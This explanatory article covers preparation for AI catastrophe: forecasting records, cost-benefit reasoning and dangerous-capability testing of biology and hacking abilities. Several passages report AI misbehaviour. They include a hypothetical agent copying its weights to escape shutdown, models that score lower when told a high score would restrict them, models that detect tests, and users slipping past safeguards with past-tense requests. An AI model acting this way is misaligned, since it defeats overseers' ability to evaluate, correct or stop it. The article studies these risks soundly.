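# Preparing for AI Catastrophe Before It Happens: Prospects and Costs

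## What it means to prepare for an AI catastrophe

Preparing for an AI catastrophe means acting beforehand to make a very large disaster caused by artificial intelligence less likely, or less deadly if it happens. The work includes forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, testing them for dangerous abilities, writing rules for the companies that build them, passing laws and drawing up emergency plans. Governments discussed the subject at a summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023. The central questions are whether people can foresee such a disaster, notice it coming and act in time, and what they give up by acting before the evidence is conclusive.

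Preparing for an AI catastrophe is harder than preparing for floods or fires. Insurers price storm damage from a long record of storms, but no such record exists for AI disasters. Some mistakes are also permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. AI is also useful in medicine, research and other fields. A system that is good at finding flaws in software helps attackers break in and defenders patch the holes, so a blunt restriction can leave defenders worse off.

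### What counts as a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is harm caused by or through AI on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, up to human extinction. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest a minimum of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which matches the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Human extinction would kill more than 100 million times as many people as a disaster with 50 deaths, and a plan designed for one may be of little use for the other.

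Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers look for a measurable way to define it. California's statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, that count includes fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model.

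Misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm. For example, a small group without a trained virologist might buy equipment to make and release a pathogen, then ask an AI model why its experiments keep failing. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Such advice may not be enough to produce a weapon. Some experts argue that a novice would still have to obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. The safeguards in the models are less reassuring. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that developers distribute models with advanced biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that users can consistently get around.

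Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human oversight in a way people cannot readily stop. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, could have access to a cloud-computing account and copy its weights to rented servers elsewhere before its operators decide to shut it down. It could then keep working from those servers, acquiring money and more machines. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such an outcome: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use that ability, and someone must deploy it where it has the access to do damage. A customer-service chatbot with no route to other computers does not meet the third condition, whatever its abilities.

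Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time were not capable of such an escape. They also reported that the length of task an agent could finish alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a judgement about abilities soon becomes outdated. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann described behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice and an early warning of loss of control.

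### The chain that prevention needs

Prevention succeeds only if someone foresees the danger, a test or other sign reveals it in a particular system, someone with authority decides to act, and the measure they choose works. Some harm may still occur, so an emergency plan has to limit it. Chinese emergency law divides similar work into four phases: preparing for and trying to prevent emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and limiting losses to fire escapes.

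A little arithmetic shows how fragile the chain is. Suppose that foresight, detection, decision and measure each hold 70% of the time, independently of one another. All four then hold in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 of cases, or about 24%. Perfect foresight would raise that only to 34%. Now let the decision fail nine times in ten, perhaps because the company that sees the warning is racing a rival, and the whole chain holds in about 3% of cases. Even flawless tests would lift that only to about 5%. These numbers are invented. The weaknesses are real enough, and Bengio and colleagues document some at every link:

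| What has to happen | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| Someone foresees the danger | Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do |
| A test or sign detects it | Some models can tell a test from real use, and in experiments some scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their deployment |
| Someone with authority decides | The company holds much of the evidence, delay costs it customers, and major laws take years while models improve month by month |
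| The measure works | Users have slipped past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense |
| An emergency plan limits the harm | Few studies show which plans work against AI-related harm |

The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that others remain when one fails. In the example above, two tests that each catch 70% of dangers would together catch 91% if their failures were independent. But a model that detects when it is being tested may evade both, and then the second test adds almost nothing.

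Even good safeguards can fail, so preparation also requires an emergency plan. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover, a separate part of their research agenda. They argued that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. Resilience can mean offline backups that let a hospital rebuild its computers after an attack, or a stockpile of vaccines. Such measures work even when nobody foresaw the particular attack, but they do much less against a harm that leaves nobody alive to recover.

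### Acting without proof

Each step of preparation requires acting on incomplete knowledge. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the term to loss of control, where policymakers have to prepare while the likelihood, nature and timing of the danger are all unclear.

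Acting early has a drawback, as shown by rules that use training computation to decide which models need extra care. Developers have found that models perform much better when they compute for longer while answering a question. Training computation doesn't measure those gains, so the rules may miss some of the models they were meant to cover.

Waiting for evidence is also risky, because the evidence can be out of date before anyone uses it. "Uplift studies" compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone. The first such studies of harmless stand-ins for bioweapons work found small effects or none, and most of the results were not statistically significant. A later study, which used models with the relevant safeguards removed, found that they helped substantially. Small and perhaps unrepresentative samples may explain part of the difference, but the models had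 also improved, so a minister reassured by the early results would have been relying on evidence about older systems.

The dilemma is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an earlier version, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, as the philosopher Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with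 leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Something similar may be happening with AI. A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and repairing a model after release can disrupt everything built on it. But the comparison is limited, because controlling the car became expensive but stayed possible, since governments could still change the fuel. No later law can recall published weights, and several generations of models may appear while a legislature drafts a statute.

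Collingridge thought prediction mostly hopeless and favored decisions that are easy to correct. He wanted people to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and someone who can predict nothing about future errors cannot tell how much of it to buy. The advice is also harder to apply to AI, because people can learn only from mistakes they survive. It therefore works better for policies, such as a reporting rule that a legislature can quickly repeal if it proves useless, than for the disasters themselves.

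### Weighing the two kinds of error

Whoever sets the test score that triggers action has to balance false alarms (acting against a danger that isn't there) against missed alarms (failing to act against a real one). A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also delays more harmless systems.

A missed alarm is easier to recognise afterwards than a false one, because it can end in a disaster that everyone sees. When a precaution works, no disaster happens, so critics can easily mistake it for a response to a false alarm. In 2025 OpenAI switched on stronger safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that these products could help a novice do severe biological harm. If no novice ever uses them to build a biological weapon, that won't show whether the safeguards were needed.

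The simplest way to weigh the errors is to compare what a measure costs with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of that risk the measure removes, H the size of the harm in money, and C the full cost of acting, including the benefits people give up. Then act if

p × r × H > C

If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $200 billion. A measure that removes a quarter of that risk is worth up to $50 billion. If the measure costs $20 billion, it pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.8%.

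r depends on how reliable each link in the chain is. Four links that each hold 70% of the time give an r of roughly a quarter. If one of them holds only 10% of the time, r falls to about 0.03 and the same measure is worth about $7 billion. A bad measure can have a negative r. An example is a ban that keeps AI tools from the people who defend computer networks while attackers keep using models they have already downloaded.

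If p is 2%, the catastrophe would not have happened 98 times in 100 even if nobody had prepared. People who follow the rule will therefore pay for many precautions that look like false alarms in hindsight, and they will have been right to pay. A run of years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the spending was foolish, and no evidence that it went to the right precautions.

The formula is still too simple. It treats the choice as now or never, but waiting can be valuable because a year of research might move p from 2% to 0.2% or to 10%. It also reduces harm to a sum of money, so extinction and a needless product delay differ only in the size of H, even though the delay can be ended next year and extinction rules out any later correction.

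Disagreement about p may be the most awkward omission. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, someone who puts p at 0.1% should pay at most $2.5 billion for the measure, and someone who puts it at 10% should pay up to $250 billion. Both can do the sum correctly and still oppose each other's policy. Some people who distrust any such estimate turn to the precautionary principle, which lets a serious threat justify action without scientific certainty. Collingridge would have rejected the sum, because he held that nobody can list the possible outcomes early in a technology's life, let alone attach probabilities to them. Croy thought this went too far. He argued that people can make reliable predictions about many technologies to some degree, and that they can find out how far to trust those predictions by checking them.

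## How well AI dangers have been forecast

Croy's advice to check predictions works for only some forecasts about AI. If someone predicts that a model will reach a certain score on a mathematics test by 2025, anybody can look up the score. A prediction that AI will help terrorists make a biological weapon is harder to check, because the terrorists may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and a government that stops them may keep quiet about it. A claim that AI has a 3% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100 cannot be checked before then. Most of the forecasts that have been checked are therefore about when AI will gain an ability, which is only the first step towards harm.

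### When abilities arrive

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced one of the largest sets of forecasts about such dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in contests to predict world events, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by the time it was written. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and a fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 9.7%,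 and the experts 24.6%.

A single mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all four misses, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. But forecasters had made the same mistake in an earlier experiment. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the results. Steinhardt and users of the prediction website Metaculus did comparatively well. Forecasts from superforecasters recruited through the platform Hypermind were too low by the widest margins. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved.

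The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026. The table adds forecasts from LEAP's spring 2026 round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and from a review by the writer Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

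| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad? | XPT, 2022: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) for what happened | July 2025 |
| When will AI solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank? | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Solution published September 2026 |
| How long a software task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | LEAP experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours of human work | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
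| What will OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, at a yearly rate, by the end of 2026? | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| What will hydrogen made with renewable power cost in 2024? | XPT, 2022: $4.50 (superforecasters) and $3.50 (experts) per kilogram | $7.50 |

The people who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology, including hydrogen, so they weren't simply pessimistic about inventions.

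Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were also too slow. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the early part of the curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% on a test represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months looks negligible at 2% but passes 60% two and a half years later. Extending the trend might have worked better. Over all 38 questions in the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

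Some famous people have erred in the other direction, predicting progress too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, listed five as settled by September 2026, and only one had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five predictions picked for their prominence can't establish much. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

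The most detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes the next few years step by step, with AI taking over AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. By August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average them.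 In February, averaging over single predictions instead of categories gave 75%.

Three months later, the scenario appeared to have underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted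 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate.

A planner who followed these forecasters would have had to revise their timeline in both directions within a year and a half. The forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. Other well-informed people still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

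### What harm follows

Forecasts of harm are fewer and vaguer. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, AI systems might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon unless developers and the government put safeguards in place. He said this would let many more people carry out a large attack.

Amodei's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and it looks at least partly right. By early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter biological-risk levels for their models, as the AI Futures Project noted when it graded a similar prediction of its own. They did so partly as a precaution, so this is weaker evidence than a measured ability would be. Nobody has publicly reported a large biological attack carried out with AI. Safeguards may have prevented one, the laboratory work may still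 be too hard for novices, or perhaps nobody capable has tried. Because Amodei's forecast is consistent with all three explanations, it is nearly useless as a test of his foresight, though it is still useful as a warning.

A better-designed forecast linked the harm to a measurable AI ability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level in 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The experts' timing was therefore wrong by years, and their estimate of a fivefold rise in risk, which nobody could check, remains a guess.

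Predictions about hacking have been more accurate. *AI 2027* described a leading model in late 2025 that was good at hacking. In its February review, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was already very strong at helping human hackers, but it was unsure what AI could do alone. Anthropic had provided some evidence on that in November 2025, when it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's account, AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in for a few decisions. Few of the attempted intrusions succeeded. The scenario was right about the type of danger and its approximate date, but this was espionage on a modest scale, far from a catastrophe.

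The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this. It also predicted that the extreme chatbot behaviour of 2023 and 2024 would not recur in 2025. That year, in the "MechaHitler" episode, Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. The reviewers counted this only as a possible miss because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

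The harm AI does is not closely tied to its abilities. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though AI's abilities advanced well beyond their forecasts. To predict harm from an ability, a forecaster has to guess who will have access to it, what they will want and how well others will defend themselves, and there are no trend lines for any of these.

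### How likely a catastrophe is

In the XPT, the median superforecaster also gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

The organisers hoped that debate would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. Participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. After months of forecasting and debate, few participants had changed their minds about AI.

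The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their forecasts. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group giving a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind and the sceptics giving 30%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon, and how completely, AI could go wrong.

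AI researchers as a group are more worried than the superforecasters. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered each version, so individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the wording apparently affected the answers as much as anything the respondents knew. People who are good at building AI also aren't necessarily good at predicting it, as the guess of 2054 in the table shows.

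No one can ever score these forecasts meaningfully. Forecasting contests usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% earns a score of 0.00001 and the experts' 3% earns 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, so they barely help in judging which forecast was better. If AI does kill everyone, the experts' forecast will have been closer, but no one will be left to score it.

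Survival to 2100 would also be little evidence of which group was right. Someone who considers the two groups equally credible today should then raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to just under 51%, because both groups considered survival very likely (99.6% for the superforecasters and 97% for the other group). A single outcome is not enough to test such small probabilities of disaster. Weather forecasters can test theirs by checking how often it rained on the hundreds of days when they gave a 3% chance of rain.

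Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions gives little help in judging their long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters underrated AI progress most, but these results don't support the inference that they probably underrated the danger too.

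The estimates are still useful because they show where people disagree and what evidence might change their minds, and because economists need a probability for their models of how much to spend. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. In the earlier example, a $20 billion measure paid for itself if the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe was above 0.8%. Both XPT groups put the probability of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity above 0.8%, and such a disaster would cost far more than $10 trillion. Superforecasters and experts could therefore both support the measure, provided they agreed that it would work.

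### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good at forecasting. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points per question, on a scale where zero means a tie. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25, and over the summer by 0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on its own benchmark in July, announcing that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

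These contests reward skill at forecasting questions that have plenty of past data and are answered within months. Typical questions in the spring round, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Some ForecastBench questions also come with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line* (2026), a critic writing as Dominus calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price they were given. This may not reflect badly on the forecasters, since the price may be very accurate. But a market on human extinction is a poor guide, because people who bet on extinction and were right could not spend their winnings, so forecasters who rely on prices would have little useful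 information.

Rare disasters also make forecasting skill hard to judge. In the XPT, an algorithm that predicted no change did as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who predicts "no catastrophe" every year will be right until a catastrophe happens. Large samples don't solve this problem. A study of about a million forecasts found that events happened roughly as often as predicted overall, but with systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

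Cheap, competent AI forecasters could still help indirectly. They can answer thousands of small questions and revise the answers every day. Some of those questions could concern the steps that would come before a disaster, such as when a model will first pass a test of copying itself, and an agency could watch for sudden changes in the forecasts. AI systems might predict the timing of those steps better than experts did in 2022. People would still have to decide which steps lead to disaster, and no contest has yet measured how well anyone can do that.

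So far, forecasters have mostly been right about the kinds of danger AI poses. Amodei named biological weapons in 2023, and Kokotajlo and colleagues included capable AI hackers in their scenario months before Anthropic caught some at work. Forecasts of dates have been much worse. AI researchers' forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late, while Musk's forecasts were too early for nearly every other mental ability. There is almost no track record for forecasts of how large the harm would be. Officials who have to plan anyway can treat each forecast date as a wide range and prepare for its early end, since most panels of forecasters have predicted dates that were too late. Or they can build up abilities that would be needed in many different crises, which doesn't require a date.

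## Testing models for danger before release

A company that can't forecast when a dangerous ability will arrive can still test whether its newest model has it. The usual test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures how much a model could help someone do serious harm, or could do it unaided. Companies' safety policies typically call for these evaluations during training and both before and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

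### How a danger test works

Testers first choose a threat, such as a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus. They can't ask anyone to make one, so they write harmless tasks that stand in for the hard steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers set five tasks for 153 people with little laboratory experience, including growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

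Before running a test, the testers decide what result would matter. Companies do this by setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which an if-then commitment requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, uses CB-1 for abilities related to making known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for those related to making new ones. Hong and colleagues registered a simpler criterion in advance, counting participants as successful if they completed the three core tasks.

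The testers then run the model with the tools a capable user would have, because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. Hong and colleagues used leading models from three companies without the safety classifiers that block risky requests, and they trained every participant to use AI.

A test score means little without a human baseline. In the trial, 77 people had AI and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. After eight weeks, four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) had completed the core tasks. That difference could easily be chance, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people succeeded with AI than without it.

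Testing for hacking follows the same pattern. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. In some tasks, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. A longer test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so its true ability was probably higher.

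Finally, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, which can be a close call. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### How often a test is wrong

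Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous. The test flags 16 of those and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or about 14%, are dangerous. Four of the 886 models that pass, or about 0.45%, are also dangerous.

Most of the flags are false alarms because harmless models are so much more common. A flag still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 14%, and a pass lowers it to less than 0.5%. A flag is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, more than half of the models that both tests flagged would be dangerous. The second test would also miss about three of the 16 dangerous models that the first had caught.

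The testers can also move the threshold. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two show how the results for the same 1,000 models might change with a lower or higher threshold.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught (of 20) | Harmless models flagged (of 980) | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Share of passed models that are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
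| Low | 19 | 294 | 6% | 0.15% |
| Middle | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.45% |
| High | 10 | 20 | 33% | 1.0% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches three additional dangerous models and adds 196 false alarms, or about 65 for each additional model caught. The low threshold is better than the middle one if missing a dangerous model does more than about 65 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one. It probably does if the danger is a pandemic and a false alarm delays release by a few weeks. If the danger is a modest rise in online fraud, the high threshold may be better. A company bears the losses from delays itself, while other people bear most of the harm from a missed dangerous model, so the company has a reason to set the threshold higher than the public would want.

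All these rates are invented. Measuring the real ones would require a large set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and no such set exists. The share of dangerous models will presumably grow as AI improves. If one model in five were dangerous, about two-thirds of the models flagged at the middle threshold would be dangerous, but so would about 5% of the models that passed.

### Why a test can mislead

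High scores on computer-based tests don't always lead to success in a laboratory. Calvin Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biological problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts also tried. Yet when Hong and colleagues had novices work in a laboratory, those with AI finished their tasks no more often than those without it. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

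The laboratory trial is better evidence of what novices could do in mid-2025, because it included the manual work. It is weaker evidence about today's models, and it didn't test trained biologists. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a newer test for AI agents, in which all three laboratory runs assembled DNA successfully. SecureBio cautioned that the test covers only a small part of what making and using a pathogen would take.

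Hacking tests also omit some real-world conditions. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. Early users found that such models still needed people to direct them and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

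Test results also go out of date quickly. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had failed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, but later found that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed it in three of ten attempts. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* recounts.

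Another problem is that a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI now tells its researchers to watch for this during training, according to a Chinese news report, Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The problem makes low scores less reliable than high ones. A model can't fake a break-in that works, so a high hacking score is believable, but a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it held back. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are even more vulnerable. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated tests had found little deception or cooperation with misuse in Mythos 5, but a model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could have got the same result.

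In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour during hacking tests.

Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm that happens inside the company. During training, a model may run programs and use tools on computers with some connection to the outside world. In August 2026, a month after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed that Astra, a model still in development, might already have reached the company's highest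 threshold for hacking. OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Testing only the finished model would avoid that extra computing but leave the whole training period untested.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview showed a sudden jump in its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed in a newer version. Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight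 and had a complete, working attack by morning.

Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top score on many of the existing tests, so the researchers turned to real software. This also let them test the model on flaws nobody had found before, which it couldn't simply recall from its training. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The model's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, without specific training by Anthropic, which helps explain why such a jump is hard to forecast.

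Anthropic decided against a general release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the model's ability to build complete attacks as one of the main reasons. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

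In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects separately, where Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

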